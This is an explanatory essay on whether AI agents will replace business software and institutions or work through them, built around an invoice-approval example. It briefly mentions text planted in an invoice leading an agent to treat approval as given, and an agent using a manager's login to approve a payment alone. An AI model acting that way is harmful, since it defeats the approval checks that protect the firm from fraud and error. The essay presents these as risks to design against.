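# Will AI agents displace existing software and institutions or layer on top of them?

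## What it means to displace a system or to layer on it

AI agents are computer programs that pursue a goal by taking many steps on their own, usually by operating other software. While a chatbot can explain how to contest a bill, an agent can find the bill, write to the supplier and log the dispute. Other programs or institutions already do most of the work that companies now hand to agents. For example, accounting packages keep the books and payroll programs pay the staff. Institutions here include firms, professions, courts, government agencies and shared bodies such as scientific journals. The *incumbent* is whatever program or institution does the work now.

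People in the industry disagree about what agents will do to existing software. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, suggested in 2024 that business applications could collapse as agents take over their rules (Fisher 2024, *Microsoft CEO*). Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, expects agents to use existing software as tools. The disagreement is hard to judge if an application is treated as a single unit, because an agent can take over one part of a program and depend entirely on another.

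### Records, rules and screens

Programmers commonly divide a business program into records, rules and screens. The records are the stored data, such as the list of suppliers and each invoice's amount, date and account. The rules determine what may happen to those records, such as who may change an invoice and what must happen before the firm pays it. The screens are the pages where people read the records and enter new ones. *Presentation Domain Data Layering* (2015), an essay on software developer Martin Fowler's website, calls these parts data access, domain logic and presentation, and recommends the division mainly because it lets a programmer think about one part at a time.

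The division also lets several interfaces share one set of rules. A firm's website, phone app and API (application programming interface, a channel the system's owner provides for other programs to use) can all run on the same logic. Seen this way, an agent is one more interface, and software designers have been adding interfaces for decades. Firms have changed their databases much less. The essay notes that people often justify the division by the freedom to swap one database for another, but that one rarely hears of anyone doing so. This is one practitioner's impression from 2015, but it suggests that the records are the part most likely to stay in place.

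A *system of record* is the database an organisation treats as the authoritative account of its money, staff, customers or cases. If a manager's spreadsheet doesn't match the accounting system on a debt, the firm goes by the accounting system. The term spread through its contrast with "systems of engagement". AIIM (2011), an industry association for information management, credited the consultant Geoffrey Moore with coining that phrase for software centred on communication, whereas the older systems of record centred on transactions. In *Systems of Engagement*, Moore (2013) described the newer systems as a complement to the older ones.

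Many firms now rent their systems of record as software as a service (SaaS), which runs over the internet and is usually priced per user, or "seat". Constellation Research's *Pondering the future of enterprise software* asks what a customer is buying if the product is only a browser interface on top of a database. The obvious answer is the rules between the interface and the database, and much of the argument about agents is over who will hold those rules.

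### What makes a program an agent

There is no agreed definition of an AI agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used products, used four criteria instead of proposing another definition. An agent had to work with little human oversight, pursue a broad goal by breaking it into steps, be able to change things outside itself, and cope with vague instructions and new tasks. In practice, the second criterion meant making at least three tool calls in a row without help. *Tools* are the functions an agent can call, such as a search, a command to send an email or control of a web browser.

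*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an agent's loop as repeatedly gathering context, taking an action and observing the outcome, inside a program that runs the tools. Its glossary uses "action space" for everything the agent can reach: its tools, its permissions and the systems it can communicate with. An accounts agent with no tools can draft a payment instruction, but one with a login to the bank can make the payment.

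Agents' tools range from narrow ones, such as an API call that looks up a single customer, to general ones, such as a browser that opens any website a person could. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) counted 177,436 public tools written for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard through which agents call outside tools and data. Tools that change something, rather than reading or analysing it, rose from 27% of use, measured by downloads, in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Software work accounted for 90% of downloads, so the figures are a better guide to programmers' agents than to those in accounts departments.

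Many business agents come from companies that already sell the underlying software. Of the 30 products that Staufer and colleagues indexed, 13 were business platforms with agent features added, such as ServiceNow's. Their inclusion criteria favoured large or well-known developers, so the index probably under-represents small newcomers.

### One invoice, handled in three ways

Suppose a supplier emails a firm a $48,000 invoice, and the firm's accounting system requires a manager's approval for any purchase above $10,000. That threshold is ordinary. *Set up AP purchase invoice payment approvals*, a help page for the accounting package Sage Intacct, gives an example with three levels of approval, the highest of which starts at $10,000. In Business Central, Microsoft's accounting and business-management package, an administrator similarly sets a maximum purchase amount for each approver. According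 to Microsoft's *How to use approval workflows*, an invoice sent for approval is marked "Pending Approval" and stays locked until every required approver has agreed. Before agents, a clerk typed in the invoice and the manager clicked to approve it.

In *layering*, the new system works through the old one, which keeps running. The agent has a user account, as the clerk did. It reads the supplier and the amount from the attached PDF, logs in to the accounting system, fills in a purchase invoice and sends it for approval. The accounting system compares $48,000 with the limit, locks the invoice and notifies the manager. The clerk no longer types in the invoice and may have lost the job, but the software company still has its customer and the approval rule is still in the accounting system. Whether agents replace workers is therefore a separate question from whether they replace systems.

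Microsoft sells an agent that works much like this. According to Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview*, the agent watches a mailbox, extracts the text of each PDF invoice, looks for the supplier among the existing ones, suggests an account for each line and prepares a draft. It moves through Business Central's pages as a human user would, using captions and tooltips to choose buttons and fill in fields, so nobody has to script its path in advance. It has no approval function of its own. Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent* adds that a person must approve the agent's drafts before anything reaches the accounts, and that the firm's existing approval workflows still apply. The agent can create an entry for a new supplier, but the entry stays blocked until a person unblocks it. Firms usually telephone a new supplier's finance department before paying it, and in many places they cannot pass an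 audit without doing so.

The old $10,000 rule gives the firm only limited protection. It checks the amount in the record, so a draft that wrongly listed the $48,000 invoice as $4,800 would pass under the threshold, and somebody has to compare drafts with invoices. The rule also depends on the identity the agent uses in the system. Microsoft's *Set Up Approval Users* warns administrators not to make the same user both requester and approver in one approval group, because the system then approves that user's own requests automatically. Microsoft's agent has its own identity and leaves its own audit trail. If a firm instead let an agent use the manager's login, the agent could approve the $48,000 invoice alone, even with the rule still in place.

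*Displacement* means that a new system takes over the function of an old one, which is then retired or falls out of use. One form, displacement from above, starts by replacing the rules and the screens. The firm cancels its accounting subscription, moves its suppliers and ledger into a plain database, and writes the $10,000 rule into the agent's instructions. When the invoice arrives, the agent checks the amount, messages the manager, waits for approval and records the payment in the database. The only change the manager notices may be that the old approval page is gone.

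The accounting system's code blocks a payment until a manager approves it, and it runs the same way every time. If the agent instead writes to a plain database, the database accepts any well-formed entry from an account with permission to write. Nothing then stops the payment if the agent skips the approval step, or if text planted in the invoice leads it to treat approval as already given. A careful firm would add ordinary code between the agent and the database to check for the manager's approval, rebuilding one rule of the system it had just retired.

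Incumbents emphasize how many other rules a firm would have to rebuild to replace their software. Salesforce, which sells software for managing customers, argues that an agent connected to a "raw database" lacks the approval chains and odd exceptions written years ago that the legal department still relies on. Salesforce makes money from those rules, so it has an interest in making this argument, but a firm can test the claim by listing what its system enforces and asking which items it would miss. Constellation Research relays the opposite view, that a company that understands its own business logic can increasingly use AI to build the system itself.

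*Bypass* is displacement by a newcomer that does the work without using the incumbent. For example, a new firm in the same trade might never buy an accounting package and instead have an agent keep its ledger in a database from the first day. When a $48,000 invoice arrives, this firm has no old system to log in to, no history to move and no staff to retrain. The founders may have told the agent to ask them about anything above $10,000, or they may never have thought of it, since no set-up page prompted them for a limit. The older firm keeps using its accounting system, and the vendor notices the loss only as newcomers take business from the older firm or as enough new firms start out this way.

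According to Constellation Research, the chief executive of MongoDB said that AI start-ups, including DevRev, were choosing its general-purpose database as the foundation for their applications. DevRev hopes to disrupt the market for help-desk software. A company that replaced its current help-desk program with DevRev's would be displacing the old system and would have to move its data and retrain its staff, whereas a company that used DevRev from the start would be bypassing the older programs.

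| | Layering | Displacement from above | Bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | Stay in the accounting system | Move to a plain database | Start in a plain database |
| The $10,000 rule | The accounting system enforces it | The agent applies it, or new code does | Exists only if the founders add it |
| Screens | The agent works through them or through an API; the manager still uses them | Messages to and from the agent replace them | Never existed |
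| Accounting vendor | Keeps the customer | Loses the customer | Never had the customer |

### Why the question needs asking part by part

Real cases usually combine displacement and layering. In April 2026 Salesforce announced Headless 360, which lets agents reach its records and workflows through APIs, MCP tools and typed commands, without a browser. The month before, Salesforce co-founder Parker Harris had asked, "Why should you ever log into Salesforce again?" Salesforce has chosen to let agents displace its screens, which become optional, and layer on its records, permissions and approval chains, which it says will stay. In *From Human Interfaces to Agent Interfaces*, a conceptual paper with no measurements, Wang, Mei and colleagues (2026) expect software in general to change in this way, with screens often remaining as secondary interfaces for supervision, debugging and exceptions.

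Removing the screens can also remove a rule. Suppose the accounting system's designers had placed the $10,000 check on the payment page, so that a clerk could not click "Pay" until the manager had approved. An agent using the API would bypass that page, and the $48,000 would go out without approval, even though the firm had kept its vendor, its records and, as far as anyone knew, its rules. Winkelmeyer (2026), who leads Salesforce's work with outside developers, raises this problem in *What Salesforce Headless 360 Means For Developers*. Firms could once rely on both limits in the screens and rules in the data layer. When agents call the system directly, firms have to put all the limits in the data layer, where approval chains and validation rules apply to every caller.

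Institutions divide along similar lines. A court has its case files, its rules of procedure, and the counters and hearings where people deal with it. Someone who uses an agent to draft and file a claim is layering on the court, while two companies whose agents settle the same dispute under a private scheme have bypassed it. The division is less clean than with software because many of an institution's rules are in law, professional habit and people's memories, where no one can export them to a database. This is partly true of the invoice too, since the accounting system enforces a division of responsibility that the firm and its auditors would still want without the software.

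The invoice example bears on AI takeoff, lock-in and oversight. Takeoff, the period in which AI goes from modest to very large effects, may be slower where agents must wait for a manager and faster where newcomers have none. Lock-in, where users find a system too expensive to leave even though a better one exists, depends on who holds the records and rules. After displacement, that could be the agent's supplier. The manager's check provides oversight, but it can stop a $48,000 payment only if every way of making the payment requires it.

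## The case that agents will displace existing systems

Satya Nadella made the best-known case for displacement on a technology podcast in December 2024, although his company, Microsoft, sells a great deal of business software. Others instead expect old systems to fall out of use as new firms take customers from the firms that run them.

### From above: the rules move, then the databases

Going by the transcript in Windows Central's *Hey, why do I need Excel?*, the argument has five steps, though Nadella left the second unspoken:

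1. A business application is a database plus rules about what may happen to the records.
2. An agent can apply those rules well enough to be trusted with them.
3. An agent can read and update many databases, whereas each application looks after its own.
4. Firms will therefore keep their rules in the agents and not in the applications.
5. Once the rules are in the agents, firms will start replacing the databases.

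The third step is the most persuasive. Suppose the $48,000 invoice is for forty laptops, and the firm should pay only if the laptops have arrived and the price matches the contract. The delivery record is in the warehouse system, the price is in a contract file and the invoice is in the accounting system. None of the three can check the whole rule, so a clerk opens all three and compares them. An agent with access to all three can make the comparison, and its instructions are a natural place to keep the rule, which no system held before.

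The $10,000 approval limit is different because the accounting system already enforces it. Nadella claimed that "all the logic" would move to agents, which includes both kinds of rule, but only rules like the laptop one benefit from an agent's ability to work across databases. For the others, the argument depends on an agent applying a rule as reliably as the code it replaces.

The final step also has a gap, because a firm that could replace its database would still need a reason to do so. It would save a subscription, but it would have to move years of records and satisfy its auditors that the records had not changed in the move. In Fisher's report, Ivan Landabaso of the investment firm JME Ventures found the idea compelling but expected the transfer of rules to be slow and old systems to persist for years.

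In this forecast, layering comes first. While the rules are moving from the old software into agents, the agents still have to read from and write to the old databases, so a firm halfway through displacement looks the same from outside as one that has settled on layering permanently. The many companies now running agents on top of their accounting or sales software are therefore weak evidence for either forecast.

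### What Nadella said in 2026

In two interviews around Microsoft's annual developer conference in June 2026, Nadella described applications the same way but reached different conclusions. In Latent Space's *Satya Nadella*, he said that software companies had packaged a data model, business rules and screens together, and would now have to separate them and sell them in new combinations.

Most of the pieces would survive. Nadella saw no reason to reinvent the data model, which is the plan of what a database holds and how the entries relate, for example that every invoice belongs to one supplier. He said, "my general ledger better be a general ledger." He also wanted to keep rules that people had already worked out. For example, an agent can reuse the measures people have defined for dashboards in Power BI, Microsoft's dashboard-building tool.

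On this account, the users of software change. Microsoft has opened the data beneath its office programs, such as emails and meeting transcripts, to agents through a service called Work IQ. Nadella described asking an agent to go through a week of design meetings and propose changes to a program's code. Because he thinks agents may use this data more than people do, Microsoft wants to charge for usage on top of its per-user subscriptions. Asked in Stratechery's *An Interview with Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella About Finding Core Competencies* whether software was dead, Nadella said it was alive, but that vendors had to rebuild it for agents and change how they charged.

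Nadella also told Latent Space that firms considering writing their own replacements should buy a program whenever building and maintaining it themselves would cost more. Maintenance includes fixing security flaws, which AI now finds quickly, and a firm that owns the program pays for the computing time each fix uses. Nadella thought it would take a full budget cycle to see the resulting balance between building and buying.

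By mid-2026, Nadella had dropped his prediction that firms would replace their databases and had backed away from the claim that their business rules would move into agents. Microsoft may have learned from eighteen months of selling agents how much they depend on well-organised data. Each position also suited Microsoft's commercial interests at the time. In 2024, moving rules into agents promised to draw customers' business logic out of rival programs and into Microsoft's agents, and Nadella said the company was already trying to collapse the back ends of Dynamics, its line of business applications. In 2026, when people were asking whether AI had killed software companies, Microsoft had reason to reassure buyers that their subscriptions were still worth having.

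Other Microsoft statements from the autumn are similar. Microsoft vice president Goode (2026), in *Microsoft VP*, wrote that "the SaaS crash never came" and that agents were replacing the "human middleware" that held workflows together, meaning the people who carry information between programs. In November, according to webindia123's *Parlay tech advances into real outcomes* (2026), Nadella presented Microsoft as a complete supplier of infrastructure for business AI, including models, business data, security and cloud computing. Such a supplier can profit whether or not the old applications survive.

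### Programs written for a single use

Nadella also suggested in his 2024 interview that an agent could someday "generate all of Excel". If agents can write whatever program a task requires, firms will need less packaged software. This argument has become stronger as models have improved at programming.

Packaged software exists partly because programs have been expensive to write. A vendor recovers the cost of one program by selling it to thousands of customers, each of whom gets features it never uses and lacks a few it wants. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, said at Davos in January 2026 that software might become "essentially free". According to NewsX's report of his remarks, developers may then no longer need to spread the cost of a program over millions of users.

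Cao (2026) argues in *Agentic Software* that the agent itself is the software and the code it writes is a temporary tool. Programmers write every decision in ordinary software in advance, whereas an agent's language model makes decisions as it works, writing and running code when needed and then discarding it. Suppose an accounts manager wants to know which suppliers raised their prices by more than 5% this year. Without an agent, the manager looks for a suitable report in the accounting package or buys an add-on that produces one. An agent can write a short program to compare this year's invoices with last year's, run it once and delete it.

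Cao also gives a mathematical argument that the shift is inevitable. A program with *n* components has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of components. Each pair may or may not interact, so there are 2 to the power *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible patterns of interaction. With ten components, that is 2 to the power 45, or about 35 trillion. Cao argues that people's ability to reason about such complexity is fixed, while that of models grows with computing power.

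This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the formula gives an upper limit that real programs do not approach, as Cao acknowledges, and programmers divide programs into modules so that most components never affect one another. An agent that writes code only for today's question has fewer cases to handle. But if the tax on an invoice depends on nine other facts, it still depends on them when an agent writes the code.

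Throwaway programs are also better suited to producing reports than to keeping records. The price comparison only produces an answer, which the manager can check against a few invoices. But a payment program changes the ledger, so if an agent rewrote the program every morning, Tuesday's version might treat a refund differently from Monday's, and the mistake would remain in the accounts after the program was deleted.

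Agents have struggled with this kind of accumulation. Cao cites EvoClaw, a benchmark in which agents make a long series of updates to the same program. Twelve leading models scored above 80% on isolated tasks but at most 38% when each change built on the last. Models have improved since those tests, so the figures probably understate what agents can do now. Still, errors that carry forward are a greater problem in a ledger than in a report. If throwaway code displaces packaged software, it will probably replace dashboards and small reporting tools well before accounting systems.

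The people making this case stand to gain from it. Amodei's company sells models that write code, and Cao works for an investment company in Shenzhen. Y Combinator, a prominent American investor in start-ups, has drawn a different conclusion from the low cost of producing code with AI. According to UrbanGeekz (2026), Jared Friedman argued in the firm's summer 2026 call for new companies that if AI has made the older software vendors vulnerable, challenging them is the biggest opportunity for start-ups in a decade. Such challengers would still sell the same software to many customers, so packaged software would survive even if the older vendors lost.

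### From outside: firms that never had the old systems

An old system can also fall out of use because the firm that runs it loses its customers. In a 2025 call for "full-stack AI companies," reprinted by Confluence VC Weekly, Y Combinator told founders, "Instead of selling to the dinosaurs, you could make them extinct." For example, someone who believes that AI can do legal work could start a law firm staffed with agents and compete with existing firms, rather than build an agent and sell it to them.

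General Legal, a firm backed by Y Combinator, offers on Y Combinator's website to review and negotiate a contract for a flat $500, and guarantees each round of changes within three hours. About a month after it announced a private preview, more than 20 growing companies had moved their commercial contracts to the firm. These figures come from the firm's own advertisement, and its lawyers still handle the substantive risks and give tailored advice. The figures show that a newcomer can sell legal work this way, but not that established law firms are losing much business to it.

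In 2025 the consulting firm BCG described the extreme case, an "AI-only" firm with no employees, in which specialised agents do the work and a central agent coordinates them. Its example is a hypothetical insurer that charges half the usual premium, settles claims in minutes and never closes. Such a firm's costs would be mainly computing and energy, and BCG expected AI models to keep getting cheaper to use while wages rise. The firm could add or remove agents as demand changed, and decisions made at the top would reach every agent at once.

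The halved premium is an illustration with no calculation behind it. Insurers pay out much of what they collect as claims, and replacing staff does not reduce losses such as flood damage. For an insurer without employees to cut premiums by 50%, much of the saving would have to come from something other than wages, perhaps from detecting fraud or choosing customers more carefully.

No such firm existed in 2025, and BCG did not know whether to expect one in five years or fifteen. Agents still had trouble coordinating with one another, and no country recognised an AI as a legal person, so human founders would have to sign the documents and bear the legal duties. BCG expected the first examples in fields that involve little physical work, such as software development, algorithmic trading and digital marketing. As evidence that investors took the idea seriously, it reported that roughly half of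 a group of AI start-ups offered agents as replacements for particular jobs and that more than 10% aimed to automate whole teams or departments. However, existing employers would buy most of these products, for tasks such as bookkeeping, so the start-ups would be supplying those employers rather than bypassing them.

In *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that firms made entirely of AI systems would outgrow those run by people. Such a firm could copy its best engineer or most successful team as often as it could afford the computing power. The copies could share everything they learned, and an AI chief executive could follow work across the company that a human one sees only in summaries. Successful firms could then copy themselves, which human firms cannot do because their skills and culture are in people's heads. The essay assumes AI that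 can do almost anything a person can, and Patel gives only a 25% chance that it roughly describes how such firms will work.

Whether agents bypass existing institutions also matters to forecasts of AI takeoff. Speeding up one step of a process does little if the work waits at the next. An agent might draft an invoice in one minute instead of fifteen, but if the manager approves invoices on Fridays, the supplier gets its money no sooner. An AI that filled a vacant job like a new remote employee would run into the same delay. Established firms have many such delays and are slow to remove them, whereas a new firm can leave them out from the start. Some people who expect a fast takeoff conclude that AI will have its largest effects through new kinds of business, and that slow adoption by old firms is a poor guide to how soon those effects will come.

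The reasoning holds for delays inside a firm, but newcomers still have to wait for customers to decide, banks to open accounts and regulators to grant licences. Some internal delays are also safeguards, because a firm that pays $48,000 without waiting for a manager would pay a fraudulent invoice just as quickly.

The forecast also assumes that old firms will not copy the newcomers in time. An established insurer has more money, more customers and more records of past claims, and it can buy the same models. But it chose its offices, contracts and procedures for an older way of working, and it would have to write some of them off to change. This handicap matters most where the new way of working is very different and newcomers can raise enough money to grow before the old firm reacts. It matters less where an agent fits into an existing department, because the old firm has less to undo.

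Part of Patel's essay supports the incumbents. If anyone can copy skilled labour, Patel expects a firm's advantage to lie in its data and its knowledge of its industry, and established firms often have more of both. BCG, which sells advice to established companies, also thinks they can respond. It suggests redesigning their work around agents, setting up a separate business that starts with the most easily automated work, or lending their reputation to AI-only firms that customers do not yet trust.

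### What each route predicts

If agents displace business applications from a layer above them, the number of user seats in those applications should fall as agents take over data entry and checking. But seats can also fall when agents only layer on top, and vendors' revenue could hold up either way because they can make up some of the loss by charging for agents' usage. *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Just Revealed 50 Million AI Agents* (Duprey, 2026) reports that total alongside a warning from the research firm Gartner that companies will scrap many AI projects because their value is unclear. The number of agents doesn't settle the question either, because even 50 million successful agents could all be working through old software.

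Retired databases would be much better evidence of displacement, especially if the firms that retired them later passed their audits. The effects of throwaway software should appear earlier, as firms cancel subscriptions to reporting tools and add-ons.

If new firms bypass older ones, software seat counts inside the older firms could hold steady for years, until their customers leave. Evidence of this would be newcomers with few staff taking a growing share of a market. Whether old software is displaced too depends on what the newcomers use. A ten-person law firm that rents the usual accounting package could take work from a firm of five hundred and still be a customer of the old vendor. BCG expects even AI-only firms to connect to existing payment processors, customer databases and tax-filing sites.

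The forecast is hard to refute soon because its dates are loose. In *Looking back from 2041*, a fictional retrospective on the Effective Altruism Forum, corporations without human workers appear in 2032, mostly as gimmicks that do not do very well, and automated management spreads over the following few years. A lack of AI-only firms in 2026 is therefore weak evidence against the forecast. The evidence would be stronger if established firms kept their market share for several years while newcomers had equally good models and enough money to grow.

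## The case that agents will layer on existing systems

Nvidia's Jensen Huang disputes an assumption behind forecasts of displacement, that agents able to rebuild existing software or do without it will do so. He thinks they rarely will. He said so in early February 2026, when software shares were falling around the world. Anthropic had just released a tool for routine legal work, and investors feared that AI would make many professional programs unnecessary. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Nvidia CEO Pushes Back Fear of AI Replacing Software Tools*, Huang told a conference in San Francisco that the idea of AI replacing software was "the most illogical thing in the world".

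### Why a capable machine would use the tools it finds

Huang asked the audience whether a person or robot with a job to do would use tools or reinvent them, and thought the answer was obviously to use them. The following month, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang*, he imagined the best agent anyone could build in ten years as a humanoid robot that comes to your house. Its hand could turn into a hammer or a scalpel, and it could boil water by beaming microwaves from its fingers. Huang thinks it would more likely look up the manual for the kitchen microwave online and press the buttons.

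In Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Accelerated Computing* (2026), Huang said that agents would use existing programs such as Excel and Photoshop, through APIs and typed commands where those exist and through buttons and menus where they don't. He said they would also query company databases, which he called "the ground truth of businesses", much faster than people do. Nvidia sells the chips that run agents and wants to sell hardware that speeds up those databases, so it would profit if agents used old software heavily.

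A robot uses an existing microwave because making one would cost far more. For the same reason, an agent uses a company's existing ledger, but small reporting tools are cheap enough for agents to write as needed.

Huang's argument is less encouraging for the companies that sell the software. When the robot uses a microwave the household already owns, the manufacturer earns nothing extra. Khan (2026), in *Nvidia’s Huang believes markets are wrong on software selloff*, reports that Huang also expects hundreds of thousands of "digital employees" to join a company's human staff, all needing software licences. But suppose a firm pays $100 a month for each of the 40 clerks who use its accounting package, or $4,000 in total. If agents take over the typing, the firm might keep five clerks to check drafts and one account for the agents, and pay $600 for six seats. The vendor would then need $3,400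 a month in usage charges to maintain its revenue, and the firm would pay that only if leaving cost more.

An agent that can learn any accounting software from its manual makes it easier for a firm to change vendors. Retraining staff is one reason firms stay with a vendor they dislike, and agents need much less retraining. A firm using agents might switch to a cheaper competitor's ledger, although it would still have to move its records.

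Huang's account of where the money will go should also worry vendors. According to Fintool, a site for investors, Huang said in the February talk that the technology industry had spent its life making "screwdrivers and hammers" and would now create "augmented labor". Huang put the industry at about $1 trillion and the world economy at about $100 trillion. If the growth is in labour, vendors could keep all their customers and still become a small part of the industry.

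### Why an agent that errs needs an exact record

In *AI Isn't Going to "Eat" Software* (2026), the research firm IDC argues that old systems will stay because an agent's language model is probabilistic and may treat the same invoice differently on two occasions. IDC expects agents to coordinate work across applications, while the core applications keep the authority to enforce rules and account for what happened.

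Six months after the firm pays the $48,000 invoice, the supplier might claim that the agreed price was higher. The firm's accountant can look up the entry, which shows the amount, the date and the manager who approved it. Auditors check samples of such entries, and a tax inspector or a court may ask for them. An agent's summary of its old messages would be a poor substitute, since it might describe the same events differently on different days. Better models would not remove the need for the record, because the supplier has no reason to take the word of the firm's own agent, even one that never made a mistake.

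A firm's records also define its terms. A sales department may count someone as a customer when they sign a contract, while the finance department waits for the first payment. An agent reporting the number of customers needs to know which definition applies. Firms have built many of these definitions into the fields of their existing systems, though often two systems define the same term differently.

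Exact records also limit the damage from errors. If an agent enters 10,000 invoices a year with 99.5% accuracy, it makes 50 wrong entries. A ledger that rejects a second invoice with the same number from the same supplier will stop some of these, and its history of changes lets staff trace and reverse others. If the agent kept the accounts in its own notes, nobody would have an independent copy to compare them with. This benefit shrinks as agents make fewer errors.

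All of this shows that a firm needs an exact store with enforced rules, but not necessarily the one it has now. A plain database with a change log and some ordinary code for checks could do the job. The cost of moving the old records and rebuilding the rules protects the current vendor. IDC, whose clients include companies that buy and sell such software, describes layering as a "transitional equilibrium" and forecasts only that agents will enhance business applications by 2027, which leaves room for displacement later.

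The argument is stronger for some public records. Where the law treats the land register as decisive, an entry in it makes someone the owner. An agent with a more accurate list of owners would not change who owns the land until the registry amended its register.

### Why organisations change more slowly than models

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the work around these systems will also change slowly. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet. By "normal" they mean that AI's effects will depend on how people and organisations take it up, as with other powerful general-purpose technologies, not that those effects will be small. They expect the transformation to take decades.

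They separate four things that forecasts often treat as one. Narayanan labels them methods, products, early adoption and adaptation in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides on the same work. In accounting, the method is a language model that can read an invoice, and the product is an agent that drafts entries in Business Central. In early adoption, clerks learn which drafts they can skim and which they have to check line by line. In adaptation, the firm then reorganises, changing its approval levels, rewriting people's jobs and persuading its auditor that the new process is sound.

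A better model improves the method at once and the product soon after, but it does little to persuade an auditor. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor add that users' habits change slowly but predictably, while reforms that need many parties to agree may take any length of time. Their example is air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks of not modernising it are plain.

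They also doubt that AI will speed up the steps that hold work back. Earlier software has already sped up much of what was easy to automate, and the remaining delays often come from regulation or other outside constraints. In law, the gains can go into competition between the parties. If lawyers on both sides can draft twice as many motions, the dispute may end no sooner.

Regulation is not the whole explanation. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, quotes a June 2026 essay in which Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI has not caused mass layoffs even in software engineering, which has little regulation. According to Willison, they found that the bottlenecks are deciding what to build, checking and taking responsibility for the result, and understanding the code and the business well enough to do both. An accounts department has equivalents of all these bottlenecks.

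A firm that has bought an agent but not yet reorganised will put the agent into its existing process, which runs on its existing software. Narayanan and Kapoor's theory predicts that this stage will last a long time. The theory gives little indication of whether a firm that has finished reorganising will still want its old ledger, so it is as compatible with slow displacement as with permanent layering.

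### The 2026 update

In November 2026 the pair restated their position with the researcher Rishi Bommasani while announcing a new research organisation (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026). *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* says they expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly. They also plan to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research, which the 2025 essay barely discussed. They still think human and organisational change will set the pace.

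Their chart plots how seriously people take AI's potential against how seriously they take the obstacles to its effects. Some people expect superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, to overcome the obstacles. Others treat today's professions and organisations as fixed and want the technology to fit around them. Kapoor and his colleagues take both the potential and the obstacles seriously. If AI speeds up drug discovery, clinical trials will still delay new medicines, so they want to find ways to make trials faster, for instance by testing more in computer simulations. On this view, the delay is partly a policy choice, and reform could shorten the period in which agents work through old institutions.

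Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the leading agents' papers. Existing business systems make many office tasks checkable. Accounting software, for example, accepts or rejects an entry within seconds, but there is no comparable check on whether a firm should drop a supplier. If the gap lasts, agents should advance fastest on work that existing systems can check.

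This forecast could hold even if AI keeps improving. *AI Links, 7/18/2026* (Kling, 2026) excerpts an interview in which Narayanan expects AI to do every task that people can specify precisely. People would keep the work that involves finding out what needs doing.

### The critics and the replies to them

The main published rebuttal is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, the group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress to superintelligence. The rebuttal argues that Narayanan and Kapoor studied the most cautious adopters, such as hospitals buying tools to predict sepsis, although the most aggressive adopters will determine how fast AI spreads. It says doctors adopted AI without waiting for their hospitals, and cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. It also cites a study in which AI use among legal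 professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

Narayanan and Kapoor answered in their 2025 guide that having access to a tool, or using it occasionally, is not the same as changing how one works. A majority of doctors in an American Medical Association survey used AI, but that included transcribing dictated notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. These surveys evidently counted different things, and they probably understate use today because of their age.

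Even if the higher figures are right, they are evidence of fast layering on existing systems. A doctor who asks ChatGPT about a treatment plan still enters the prescription in the hospital's record system. The rebuttal is stronger when the aggressive adopter is a new firm, because a competitor built around agents does not need the old hospital or law firm to adapt. In their newsletter, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan make a similar exception for criminals, who can misuse AI without reorganising anything.

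The AI Futures Project's deeper objection is that AI companies are skilled at using AI, face little regulation and can immediately use their own models for AI research. The group expected this, within two to ten years of mid-2025, to produce systems that could overcome the remaining bottlenecks, for example by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many limits lie outside the AI, so improving its design does not remove them. Even a brilliant agent has to wait for the results of a five-year drug trial. But some limits, such as a slow approval process, exist only because people maintain them, and a sufficiently persuasive system might get people to drop them. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that they are more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement arrives.

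*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a later critique, points out that slow adoption reflects the nature of institutions, not of AI. It accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about the pace of adoption, but argues that AI could still change human life more than any earlier technology. The pace of adoption is the point that matters for predicting what happens to institutions and their software.

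In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor observed that social media companies still needed people to write the business logic around their recommendation models, in systems that could run to about a million lines of code. The same critique responds that coding agents now write much of this logic, and that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote about 90% of its own code. The claim about people writing code by hand is therefore out of date. But this makes little difference to the case for layering, because business rules written as code run the same way every time, whether a person or an agent wrote them. It matters more that cheap code lowers the cost of replacing the old system.

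### What this view predicts

If agents layer on existing systems, established firms will retire few of their core databases, even as staff log in to them less often. Agents' API requests should grow quickly, with people using the screens mainly for approvals and exceptions.

A firm halfway through displacement can look the same, so a better test is where firms put new rules. Suppose a firm decides that purchases above $5,000 need a manager's approval. If it enters the limit in the accounting system, it is layering. If it only changes the agent's instructions, its rules have started to move out of the accounting system. Rules that compare several systems, such as paying for laptops only once they have arrived, may be kept in the agent's instructions whether the firm is layering or displacing.

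This view also predicts that gains will be slow and uneven. Faster drafting won't get suppliers paid sooner until the firm changes its approval process, perhaps by letting the agent immediately pay small invoices that match both the order and the delivery. Economists call such changes *co-invention*, and they take management time that no vendor can sell. Two firms with the same agent should therefore get different results, depending on how far each has reorganised. The forecast would be better supported if firms that reorganised pulled ahead of those that had only bought the agent. Small average gains in the early years would not confirm it, because they would also appear if agents were not much use in accounts departments.

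## Mainframes, PCs, browsers and phones: what new platforms did to old ones

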